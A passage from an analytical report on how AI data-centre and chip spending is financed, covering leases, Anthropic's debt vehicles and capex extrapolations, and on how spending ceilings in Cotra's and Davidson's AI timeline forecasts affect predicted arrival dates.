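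Leasing lets a hyperscaler pay rent over many years instead of a large sum now. Some of Oracle's leases last 15 to 19 years. Leasing also keeps most of the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. FactSet finds about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that the five companies don't yet record as liabilities. That is 2.5% of US GDP and more than their total reported debt.

Suppliers also help their customers borrow. Chicago Booth gives the example of Nvidia, which agreed in September 2025 to buy any data-centre capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave can't sell through early 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion. The promise makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow, and it can spend some of the money on Nvidia's chips. Chicago Booth considers this sort of support among the least transparent parts of the market and says nobody can measure it reliably.

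### Anthropic's $50 billion of debt

Anthropic shows how much a company with little cash of its own can finance with outside money. When it announced its $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has traced $34.5 billion of debt for AI chips and $15.2 billion for the data centres that will house them. Lenders arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

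The chips are Google's TPUs, with a total power of more than one gigawatt. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, along with Blackstone and several global banks. The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It must then cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Broadcom's maximum exposure is reportedly $29 billion.

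Five data-centre projects use a similar arrangement. In each, a developer's project company borrows to construct the buildings and leases them to Fluidstack, a computing company that provides the space to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay its rent. At the Lake Mariner site, for example, the developer TeraWulf is responsible for finishing the buildings, and Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for its support.

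| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Supporter if payments stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Broadcom |
| Chips, A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| Chips, B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None |
| Lake Mariner data centre | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Google, in part |
| Four other data centres | $12 billion | Various terms | Google, in part |

Lenders to the B portion receive 2.75 percentage points more than lenders to A2. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 lenders are also repaid first.

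The lease reduces how much cash Anthropic needs at the start. If the rent repaid the full $34.5 billion in equal yearly amounts over five years, at an average interest rate of 6%, Anthropic would pay about $8.2 billion a year. That is 0.025% of US GDP, compared with 0.11% if Anthropic had bought the chips outright.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on AI computing growth in the near term. Anthropic could borrow on this scale when it was much smaller. By May 2026, its annualized revenue exceeded $47 billion. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by the end of 2028, which would cost up to $690 billion at the price of the first deal.

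This seems right for the next year or so, but lenders in this case were partly relying on Broadcom's and Google's credit. They accepted Anthropic's promise without a guarantee for only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion, or 13%. Guarantees on 20 gigawatts would have to be many times larger unless lenders became more willing to rely on the AI developers' own credit.

The chips' value also matters because lenders can sell them if Anthropic fails to pay. Suppose the chips cost as much as the debt and keep 72% of their value each year, as in Epoch AI's method for pricing training runs. After two years they would be worth about $18 billion, while Anthropic would still owe about $22 billion. Selling them would leave a loss of about $4 billion, all of which the B lenders could absorb.

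But Anthropic would be most likely to default during a slump in demand for AI, when other buyers would want fewer chips too. If the chips sold for half as much, the loss would be $13 billion. The B lenders could lose their entire $4.5 billion, and Broadcom would have to pay most of the other $8.5 billion while its own sales were falling.

### Hidden leverage, credit ratings and share prices

Van Nieuwerburgh's main worry is that the new financing structures redistribute risk without removing it. A hyperscaler can report little debt while the vehicles that own its data centres have borrowed heavily, and its guarantees may not appear as debt. Columbia Business School, where he teaches, describes one Meta-linked project with roughly $27 billion of debt in a complex network of such vehicles.

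The vehicles also depend on the same few tenants, and their lenders assume that AI demand will last, builders will finish on time and equipment will keep enough of its value, so one bad surprise could affect many loans at once. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, outside money allows more spending now but makes it harder to see when investors have lent too much.

Credit-rating agencies expect the companies to need this money for years. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings forecasts negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for all six companies it studied, the usual five and SpaceX. S&P doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. FactSet was less pessimistic in July and expected cash flow at Alphabet and Microsoft to stay clearly positive in their 2026 fiscal years.

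So far, rating agencies have downgraded only Oracle, the weakest borrower. S&P lowered the company's rating in July to BBB−, one step above speculative grade. The other four companies each had total debt of about one year's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) or less. FactSet thinks downgrades of those four are unlikely in the short to medium term.

Shareholders reacted more strongly in October. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the day after its results (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026), their largest one-day fall since the company listed. By estimates made during the day, Alphabet lost $480–511 billion in market value, more than twice what it plans to invest this year. Meta's shares fell 7%, and Amazon's fell 7% in after-hours trading. Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow in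 the quarter, rose more than 2% after hours.

Investors were not necessarily reacting to cash flow, because each company had other bad news. Alphabet's advertising revenue was lower than investors expected, Meta's operating profit fell because of a $9.9 billion legal charge, and Amazon gave a cautious sales forecast. Meta also still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), so it can keep spending for some time even if investors dislike its plans.

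After a 12.64% fall in its share price, a company has to sell 14% more shares to raise the same amount. That is unlikely to stop Alphabet from raising money, since it would still be worth very roughly $3.5 trillion by the estimates above. Borrowing 10–50% of its market value, as Cotra imagined, would now bring Alphabet about $350 billion to $1.7 trillion. That would pay for a training run at the spending ceiling, though not necessarily for the whole project. It is less clear whether lenders would risk that much on one model.

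### The order of events so far

The hyperscalers' combined capex passed an annual rate of 1% of GDP around the end of 2024 with no visible effect, and its growth has sped up since. Because several companies share the spending, no lender or company had a reason to treat that level as important.

Cash flow had a clearer effect than GDP share, but it affected how the companies paid more than how much they spent. They borrowed more as capex approached operating cash flow, and Alphabet also raised money from shareholders, so they were already using both sources when capex exceeded cash flow. Even Microsoft's small cut to its 2026 plan was due to late deliveries, not a shortage of money.

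The evidence covers only one crossing and a few months. The companies also announced their latest spending plans before their shares fell in October, so those plans can't show how the companies will respond. If investors become more reluctant to fund the spending, the first sign may be in the 2027 budgets.

### If capex keeps growing 70% a year

A simple extrapolation shows when outside finance would have to become much larger. Suppose that the five companies' capex and operating cash flow are both $777 billion in 2026, since the two lines crossed during the year. Capex then grows 70% a year, operating cash flow 23% and US GDP 5%. After *n* years, the outside finance needed is:

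> $777 billion × (1.70ⁿ − 1.23ⁿ)

| Year | Capex | Share of US GDP | Operating cash flow | Outside finance needed | Outside share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.78 trillion | 2.4% | $0.78 trillion | – | – |
| 2027 | $1.32 trillion | 3.8% | $0.96 trillion | $0.37 trillion | 28% |
| 2028 | $2.25 trillion | 6.2% | $1.18 trillion | $1.07 trillion | 48% |
| 2029 | $3.82 trillion | 10.1% | $1.45 trillion | $2.37 trillion | 62% |

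Capex would pass 3% of GDP in 2027, 5% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, though slightly slower growth would delay the 10% crossing to 2030. If operating cash flow in 2026 is $700 billion, the companies would need about $95 billion more in outside funding in 2027 and $145 billion more in 2029. Dividends and buybacks would add to the outside funding needed each year.

The shortfall for 2027 looks manageable, and most forecasters expect capex to grow by less than 70% that year. Under Vanguard's forecast of $1.1 trillion in capex, the shortfall would be about $145 billion.

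In 2028 the outside finance alone would be 3% of GDP, more than all railway investment in an average year of the 1870s and 1880s. If the companies borrowed the whole shortfall, their debt would grow from $700 billion to about $2.1 trillion by the end of that year, or 1.8 times their operating cash flow, and to about three times by the end of 2029. FactSet says agencies typically consider downgrades for the four stronger companies when debt minus cash reaches 1 to 1.5 times EBITDA. That isn't quite the same ratio, but on this path the companies would probably have to accept lower ratings, sell a lot of shares or move much more of the debt into separate vehicles.

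Another way to find the limit is to assume that investors keep providing 32% of capex, the share that new debt reached in mid-2026. That would fund 70% growth in 2027. In 2028, capex could grow only 31%, to $1.73 trillion, or 4.8% of GDP. After that, it could grow no faster than operating cash flow, at 23% a year.

If investors' share stays where it is, financing starts to limit total capex at about 5% of GDP. Spending on a single training run could still grow faster than total capex. If capex grew 23% a year, the largest run's share of it would have to rise by nearly a fifth each year to keep to Cotra's schedule. Final runs now use such a small part of the companies' spending that developers could do this for many years before industry-wide financing became the limit.

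## What forecasters have assumed about spending since 2022

Later forecasters still compared how much computation AI needs with how much someone could buy, but most stopped relying on a ceiling of 1% of GDP. Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, assumed a single training run could cost several times that. Others estimated what electricity and chip supplies would allow, or looked only a few years ahead and didn't need a ceiling.

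### Cotra's 2022 update

Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Spending had little to do with the change. Her main reason was that AI might only need to automate most machine-learning research to transform the world, which is easier than doing nearly all remote work.

She described her 2020 projections of spending, hardware and algorithms as simple trendlines that she "didn't put very much thought into". She now thought that if early AI products made money, companies would put more into research, and hardware and algorithms would improve faster than the old trends implied.

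According to Hadshar, Cotra also lowered her probability of a $1 billion training run by 2025. Demand looked weak at the time, and she was somewhat surprised that companies hadn't done more to commercialise language models, for example as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

Cotra also raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2020 nearly tenfold, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one in her original estimate, big companies paid a third to a half of rental prices, and developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Her new figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that price, the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP run that had cost $1 billion in her 2020 forecast would cost about $105 million.

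Hadshar's comparison, which includes Cotra's 2022 changes, still has the ceiling at 1% of GDP. But Cotra now seemed to expect growth to slow before spending reached it. In a reply to a reader, she called the spending boom "pretty unsustainable" unless it led to transformative AI. She wrote that by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep raising that amount quickly. Her 2020 forecast put the 2040 ceiling at $386 billion.

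### Davidson's two ceilings

Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* extends the biological anchors model to ask how quickly AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence). It splits the cost of the largest training run into two parts:

> cost of the largest run = world spending on AI computation × share of that computation used by the run

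Davidson caps the first part at 10% of world output a year. Workers receive about 60% of GDP, so he reasoned that a comparable share might go to renting chips once AI did the work of human brains. He reduced this to 10% because running AI has other costs and because AI might earn less than people do now.

The cap on the second part is also about 10%. A run could reach it by using 30% of the world's chips for four months. Together, the two caps limit a single run to 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion in 2026. That is 3.4% of US GDP, compared with Cotra's cap of 1%. One of Davidson's footnotes gives 3% of world output because it still uses an older 30% cap on total spending. He accepted that such a run would be very expensive, but expected AI to be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year by then.

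Davidson's simulations usually produce AGI before total spending reaches the cap of 10% of world output, so the cap rarely matters. Chip production matters more. He expected governments, technology companies and armed forces to "wake up" at some point to how much AI could earn. They would then have plenty of money, but chip factories would take time to build.

Davidson estimated how fast production could grow by looking at several industries under pressure. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had increased its revenue by 14–29% a year, and countries in the Second World War had mostly increased munitions output by 20–45%. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, which suggests growth of 14–35% a year. He settled on 22% and said he would be surprised by less than 10% or more than 40%. These are continuous rates, so 22% compounds to about 25% over a year.

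Spending on a single training run could grow faster if the run took a larger share of the chips. In his summary, Davidson assumes that this share grows at a continuous rate of 75% a year after the wake-up, although his discussion of the evidence suggests 110%. At 75%, spending on the largest run would grow 2.6-fold a year until the run reached its maximum share of the world's computation. Open Philanthropy's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's shorter account of the work, gives this growing share a central role in scenarios where AI goes from a fifth of tasks to all of them in under a year.

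Before the wake-up, his spending path is close to Cotra's. It starts with about $10 million for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and reaches $4 billion in 2030, the same amount as in Cotra's schedule with a 2.5-year doubling time. If the wake-up came in 2030, spending on one training run would reach 1% of US GDP around 2034, eight years before the saturation date in Cotra's 2020 forecast.

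### Forecasts based on clusters, chips and power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated the growth of AI clusters in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He projected that the largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years, with its cost rising from about $500 million for GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to more than $1 trillion around 2030. The 2030 cluster would draw about 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of current US electricity production. He set no ceiling on spending as a share of GDP and thought power was probably the tightest limit on supply.

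The equipment and buildings for a trillion-dollar cluster would cost about 2.5% of US GDP in 2030 if GDP grows 5% a year. If the cluster lasted five years, a 100-day training run on all of it would cost $55 billion, or 0.14% of GDP, which is below Cotra's ceiling for a single run.

In its 2024 report on scaling to 2030, Epoch AI examined whether training computation could keep growing fourfold a year, given the limits set by power, chip production, training data and delays in moving information between chips. Berg and Ho write that this trend would lead to a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. Such a run would cost about $40 billion in 2030 if performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, starting from Grok 4's cost per FLOP. That is only 0.1% of GDP, so physical limits could stop the growth of training runs long before spending reached Cotra's ceiling.

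In 2025, Berg and Ho analyzed how much a government could speed this up. They estimated that an Apollo-sized budget could buy a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP, and checked this estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American buyers. If one project controlled most of the resulting hardware, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which they estimate is about two years ahead of the ordinary trend.

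They estimated that these chips would need 7.4 gigawatts and concluded that chips would run short before power did. Developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first.

The power estimate looks much too low. Epoch AI now finds 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the largest sites with Nvidia chips. At that rate, 27 million would need more than 22 gigawatts. Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that chips running at 40% of their peak speed would draw only 40% of their full power. In practice, a chip can draw nearly full power while running far below its peak speed. Without that assumption, their estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity.

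They also note that a crisis over Taiwan might prompt a national project while cutting off the supply of chips.

### AI 2027 and its authors' later model

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research. By late 2025 OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on data centres, which hold the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s and draw two gigawatts, and it is preparing a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP.

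The compute forecast behind the story projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, and that the leading company's share will rise to 15–20%. The forecast covers too short a period to need a long-run spending ceiling.

The group's later AI Futures Model covers a longer period. It predicts when AI will become so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the original version of the model estimated the computation required from measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, whereas Cotra based the estimate on the brain. In the model, growth in computation slows over time, which partly replaces Cotra's spending ceiling but sets no fixed limit.

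### The assumptions side by side

| Forecast | Starting point and growth | Highest spending considered | Share of US GDP | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4-fold a year | The ceiling | 1% | One run |
| Cotra, 2022 | $1 billion by 2025 less likely | The same ceiling | 1% | One run |
| Davidson, 2023 | $10 million in 2022, $4 billion in 2030, then up to 2.6-fold a year | 1% of world output | 3.4% | One run |
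| Davidson, 2023 | 1.25-fold a year after the wake-up | 10% of world output | 34% | All AI computation, per year |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | $500 million in 2022, then tenfold every two years | $1 trillion in 2030 | 2.5% | Purchase of one cluster |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Computation grows fourfold a year | About $40 billion in 2030 | 0.1% | One run |
| Berg and Ho, 2025 | $244 billion a year from the start | The same, for three years | 0.8% | One national project, per year |
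| AI Futures Project, 2025 | World computation grows 2.25-fold a year | $100 billion by late 2025 | 0.3% | One company's data centres |
| AI Futures Model, 2026 | Growth slows over time | – | – | – |

The percentages for Davidson use the 2026 ratio of world output to US GDP, and those for 2030 assume that US GDP grows 5% a year.

Only Davidson clearly raised the ceiling on spending for a single training run. Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI used physical limits instead of a spending ceiling, and forecast that the largest run of 2030 would cost $40–55 billion, compared with $5.7 billion in Cotra's 2020 schedule. They therefore expected spending to rise much sooner than Cotra did, but their 2030 figures are still well below her ceiling.

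### How the dated predictions have done

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion run in 2025 | About $400 million in 2020 dollars |
| Cotra, 2022 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025 | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Davidson, 2023 | $4 billion run in 2030 | On course for 2027–2029 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | One-gigawatt cluster costing tens of billions of dollars in 2026 | Colossus 2: 1.25 gigawatts, about $47 billion |
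| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027 | About $1 trillion in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Fourfold yearly growth in computation: about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, 4 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026 | Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ in mid-2025, no larger run published |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Leading company with 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 | OpenAI with 1.74 million |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | About 19 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025 | About 16 million |

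Cotra was right to become less confident in a $1 billion training run. Her 2020 estimate of the price of computation was about three times too low for 2025, and her revised estimate was about three times too high. Her spending forecast was still far more accurate than the one from a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median superforecaster expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million.

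Costs could reach Davidson's $4 billion early. If they grow 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, they will pass $4 billion in early 2027. If they only double each year from the present record, they will pass it in 2029.

He was further off on the industry as a whole. He put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion and cited extrapolations that it would grow 15-fold, to $300 billion, by 2030. Goldman Sachs counts $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. If about two-thirds of that goes to computing equipment, and chips are half the equipment's cost, the chip market has already reached roughly $330 billion.

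Growth has also been faster than Davidson thought likely after a wake-up. His upper figure of 40% compounds to 49% a year, while hyperscaler capex grew 73% in 2025 and is on course to grow 87% in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because his figure refers to the number of chips and excludes price rises, while capex includes buildings and more expensive memory. Chipmakers can also produce more AI chips by making fewer chips of other kinds, which he expected.

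Davidson expected the largest training run's share of computation to grow much faster than total chip production. Total investment has risen sharply, but the published record for a single run has not increased since mid-2025. Some growth in single runs may be secret, but the money has clearly gone into many uses besides one enormous run.

Aschenbrenner forecast both cluster size and total investment well, but his next forecast is harder to meet. He expected a ten-gigawatt cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars around 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI knows to be under construction will have about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power that year. Even if the record for cluster power keeps doubling every ten months, it won't reach ten gigawatts until mid-2029.

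Nobody has published a training run large enough to keep Epoch AI's fourfold trend going to the end of 2026, but OpenAI could afford one. If it spent $2.4 billion, the upper end of the rough range for 2026, on a single final run this year, it could buy about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The two results for *AI 2027* are 70% and 84% of the predicted levels. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts overall progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The agreement is partly luck, since the update measures more than computation, but the scenario seems to have somewhat overestimated the pace of both computation and overall progress.

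Berg and Ho described what a national project could do and didn't predict that one would happen, so their analysis can't be scored as a forecast. Private companies have nonetheless passed the budget that Berg and Ho assumed. Goldman estimates AI investment in the United States in 2026 at $581 billion, more than twice the $244 billion a year in their analysis. That money hasn't produced a training run close to 10²⁹ FLOP, because no single organisation controls the chips.

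### What the retrospectives found

Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox graded Davidson's model in 2025, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's forecast. Davidson and Cotra were both close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but they ignored the growing length of training runs and expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year instead of 200%. Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's figures.

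The favourable grade for spending is still justified for the years to 2025, even if only final training runs are counted. The cost of the largest run grew about 3.3-fold a year, from $1 million in 2020 to $400 million for Grok 4, compared with the fourfold annual growth Cotra had expected.

Her growth rate after 2025, 1.4-fold a year, looks much worse because it is well below both Epoch AI's current trend and the slower growth in the published record. Her $1 billion threshold for funding to become difficult now seems too low, since Alphabet and Amazon each generate more than $165 billion a year in operating cash flow.

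Astral Codex Ten quotes a broader criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for core variables. Using a range for the growth rate of spending would have given the forecast a wider spread of dates.

### Whether to keep a fixed cap

Any forecast that covers several decades needs some limit on spending. If Aschenbrenner's clusters kept growing tenfold every two years after 2030, a single cluster would cost $10 trillion in 2032, nearly a quarter of US GDP. The supply of chips and power can't limit spending forever, because people can build more factories and power stations if they have enough money and time. Cotra's model runs to 2100, so it needs an assumption about how much of its income a society will spend on AI. A cap set as a share of GDP is simple, and readers can easily change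 it.

The right share of GDP depends on what AI earns, but Cotra based hers mainly on expensive projects like Apollo, which brought in almost no revenue. Davidson estimated that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. If a developer kept a tenth of that, it could recover the cost of a $325 billion training run in four months, so its investors would have little reason to stop at 1% of GDP.

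A developer might also find better uses for the money before its training runs became that large. Davidson notes that if a run would cost $1 trillion, it would be worth spending $500 billion on research to double FLOP per dollar. Spending on individual runs could then level off while total spending on AI kept rising.

A fixed spending cap adds little to a forecast for the next few years, because chips, power and financing will probably limit a single training run before the cap does. For a longer forecast, Davidson's two limits seem better than Cotra's single figure, because forecasters can track the two quantities separately and let them grow at different rates, as they have so far. Davidson limits world AI investment to 10% of world output, and it is now about 0.9%. He also limits a single training run to 10% of the world's AI computation. Final training runs at OpenAI, the developer with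 the most computation, use about 0.5%.

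## How much the ceiling changes the predicted arrival date

If Cotra had set the ceiling at 10% of GDP instead of 1%, the median year when somebody could afford to train a transformative model would move from 2052 to between 2047 and 2049. Halving the 1% ceiling would delay it by one to two years. These effects are small because spending is only one of three sources of growth, and the other two can make up for a large difference in spending within a few years.

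### Growth before and after the ceiling

The computation that someone can afford in year *y*, converted into its equivalent with 2020 algorithms, is:

> *C*(*y*) = *S*(*y*) × *H*(*y*) × *A*(*y*)

*S*, *H* and *A* are again spending, FLOP per dollar and the improvement in algorithms since 2020. Because the three are multiplied together, their growth rates in orders of magnitude a year add. A quantity that doubles every *T* years grows by 0.301 ÷ *T* orders of magnitude a year.

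| Source of growth | Doubling time | Before the ceiling | After the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2 years, then 23 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Hardware | 2.5 years | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Algorithms | 2–2.5 years | 0.12–0.15 | 0.12–0.15 |
| Total | | 0.39–0.42 | 0.25–0.28 |

At the lower total, affordable computation grows about 2.5-fold a year until spending reaches the ceiling, and a tenfold increase takes 2.6 years. After that, spending grows only as fast as GDP, and a tenfold increase takes 3.9 years.

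It follows that multiplying the ceiling by some factor *k* moves a late enough date by:

> years = log₁₀ *k* ÷ growth after the ceiling

A tenfold change in the spending ceiling moves the predicted arrival date by at most 1 ÷ 0.25, or about four years. This maximum doesn't depend on how fast spending grew before it reached the ceiling.

### Three different ceilings

The ceiling's effect on a predicted date depends on how much computation a transformative model needs. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the median requirement for each of Cotra's six anchors. Three are for brain-sized models that differ in *horizon*, roughly the length of task the model learns from. A short horizon is up to about 17 minutes of the model's experience, a medium one up to 12 days and a long one up to 32 years.

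The table starts from the 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Cotra's inputs imply for 2025 and applies the lower growth rates given above. It includes 10³⁰ FLOP, which isn't the median of any anchor, because early saturation makes a large difference there. A minus sign means an earlier date.

| Requirement, 2020 algorithms | Date with the 1% ceiling | Ceiling of 10% | 1% reached in 2026 | Ceiling of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
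| 10²⁸ FLOP (human lifetime) | 2027 | 0 | −1.0 year | 0 |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2032 | 0 | −5.6 years | 0 |
| 10³² FLOP (short horizon) | 2037 | 0 | −2.8 years | 0 |
| 10³³ FLOP (genome) | 2040 | 0 | −1.4 years | 0 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP (medium horizon) | 2044 | −0.6 years | 0 | +1.2 years |
| 10³⁷ FLOP (long horizon) | 2054 | −3.9 years | 0 | +1.2 years |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP (evolution) | 2070 | −3.9 years | 0 | +1.2 years |

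Raising the ceiling from 1% to 10% of GDP changes nothing for requirements met by 2042, when spending reaches 1%. Spending then keeps doubling every two years until late 2049. Later requirements are met sooner than under the 1% ceiling, by a margin that grows over those seven years to just under four years and then stays there. The long-horizon model's date moves from 2054 to 2050.

A single training run that used 1% of GDP, the forecast's ceiling, in 2026 would cost about 180 times the amount in Cotra's schedule for that year. It would buy about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which her schedule doesn't reach until late 2031. If training transformative AI takes exactly that much computation, its predicted arrival date would be nearly six years earlier.

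The advantage then shrinks, because spending has already reached the ceiling and can only grow with GDP. Affordable computation grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year from 2026, compared with 0.39 in the original schedule, which catches up in 2042. Reaching the ceiling early therefore brings forward the dates for requirements met before 2042, but not for those met later, which include the medians for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors.

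The chance that training is affordable by 2030 would rise to what the original model gives for 2034. The calculation assumes that money alone is enough. A developer who tried to buy that much computing in one year would probably find too few chips for sale or drive up their price.

With a ceiling of 0.5% of GDP, spending levels off in 2040 instead of 2042, and every requirement met much later is delayed by 1.2 years. The ceiling would be this low if a project cost ten times as much as its final training run, as OpenAI's research computing did in 2024. Historical spending suggests ceilings from 0.2% (the Manhattan Project) to 5% (the largest investment booms), a 25-fold range that moves late arrival dates by about five and a half years.

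### When algorithms stop improving

The table assumes that algorithms improve without limit, but Cotra capped the improvement at two orders of magnitude for the short-horizon model, three for the medium-horizon model and four for the long-horizon model. At her rates, algorithms would take about 20 years to reach the medium-horizon limit, so they would contribute little further progress by the mid-2040s, though the slowdown in her model is gradual.

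After both limits are reached, growth is only 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, nearly all of it from hardware. The spending ceiling then matters more because there are fewer other ways to get more computation. Raising the ceiling tenfold brings the predicted arrival date forward by up to 7.5 years instead of four, and halving it delays the date by 2.3 years instead of 1.2.

The new median at the start of this section is a range because it depends on how long algorithms keep improving. If they still improve at the usual rate in the 2040s, a 10% ceiling moves the median from 2052 to late 2048. If they have stopped improving by 2042, the ceiling moves it to early 2047. The exact median for Cotra's model should lie between these dates.

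### Cotra's aggressive and conservative medians

Cotra also ran the model with the most aggressive and most conservative inputs she considered reasonable. The aggressive inputs gave a median arrival date for transformative AI of about 2040. For the conservative inputs, Rohin Shah's 2020 summary gives a median of 2080, while *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* quotes about 2090 from the fourth part of her draft. Cotra edited the draft after circulating it, which may explain the difference.

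| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2080 or 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

These medians are 40 or 50 years apart, about ten times the effect of a tenfold change in the ceiling. But they reflect changes to several inputs, so the gap can't show how much spending contributed. In the aggressive case, for example, Cotra gave half of the weight, rather than a quarter, to the two least demanding anchors, the human lifetime and the short-horizon model.

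The range is also lopsided, with 10 years on the early side and 30 or 40 on the late side. The slowdown in growth probably accounts for part of this. A tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by 2.6 years before spending reaches the ceiling, 3.9 years afterward, and 7.5 years once algorithms have stopped improving too. An error of the same size in orders of magnitude therefore shifts the date by more years if it makes the date later.

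### The model with superforecasters' inputs

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more informative test, using some answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as inputs to Cotra's model and keeping her estimates of the computation required. The institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions.

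| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time for spending | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 (2020 draft) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Doubling time for FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time for the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
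| Median date | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The median predicted arrival date was about 2065 with the most aggressive inputs from the superforecasters and after 2100 with the most conservative. Those inputs correspond to a 90% confidence interval for the group's median answer, so they don't cover the full disagreement among individuals.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model predicts transformative AI around 2090, with about a 35% probability of it by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' own median probability for 2070 was 3.75%. Many would presumably have rejected the model or its requirements.

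The ceiling had no effect on these results. Spending that starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years reaches only $17 billion by 2100, less than 0.01% of that year's GDP. Even with the most aggressive inputs, spending doesn't reach the ceiling this century. The 40-year delay comes from much slower spending growth and from the changes to hardware.

Hadshar found that the doubling time for spending was the largest single reason for the gap. The published spreadsheets change spending, hardware and algorithms together, but a rough calculation can isolate the effect of spending. In 2052, Cotra's schedule has one training run costing $551 billion, while the superforecasters' inputs imply $325 million, about 1,700 times less. If algorithms have reached their limits by then, cheaper hardware and slow growth in spending would take another 21 years to make up the difference, so changing the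 spending inputs alone would move the median from 2052 to about 2073.

Changing the hardware inputs alone moves the predicted arrival date to about 2064. Changing both the hardware and spending inputs gives 2091, close to the published result, so the approximation seems sound. The combined delay is longer than the sum of the two separate delays because slower hardware progress takes longer to make up for lower spending. The superforecasters' forecast of faster algorithmic progress hardly matters at such late dates because the rerun kept Cotra's limits on total improvement.

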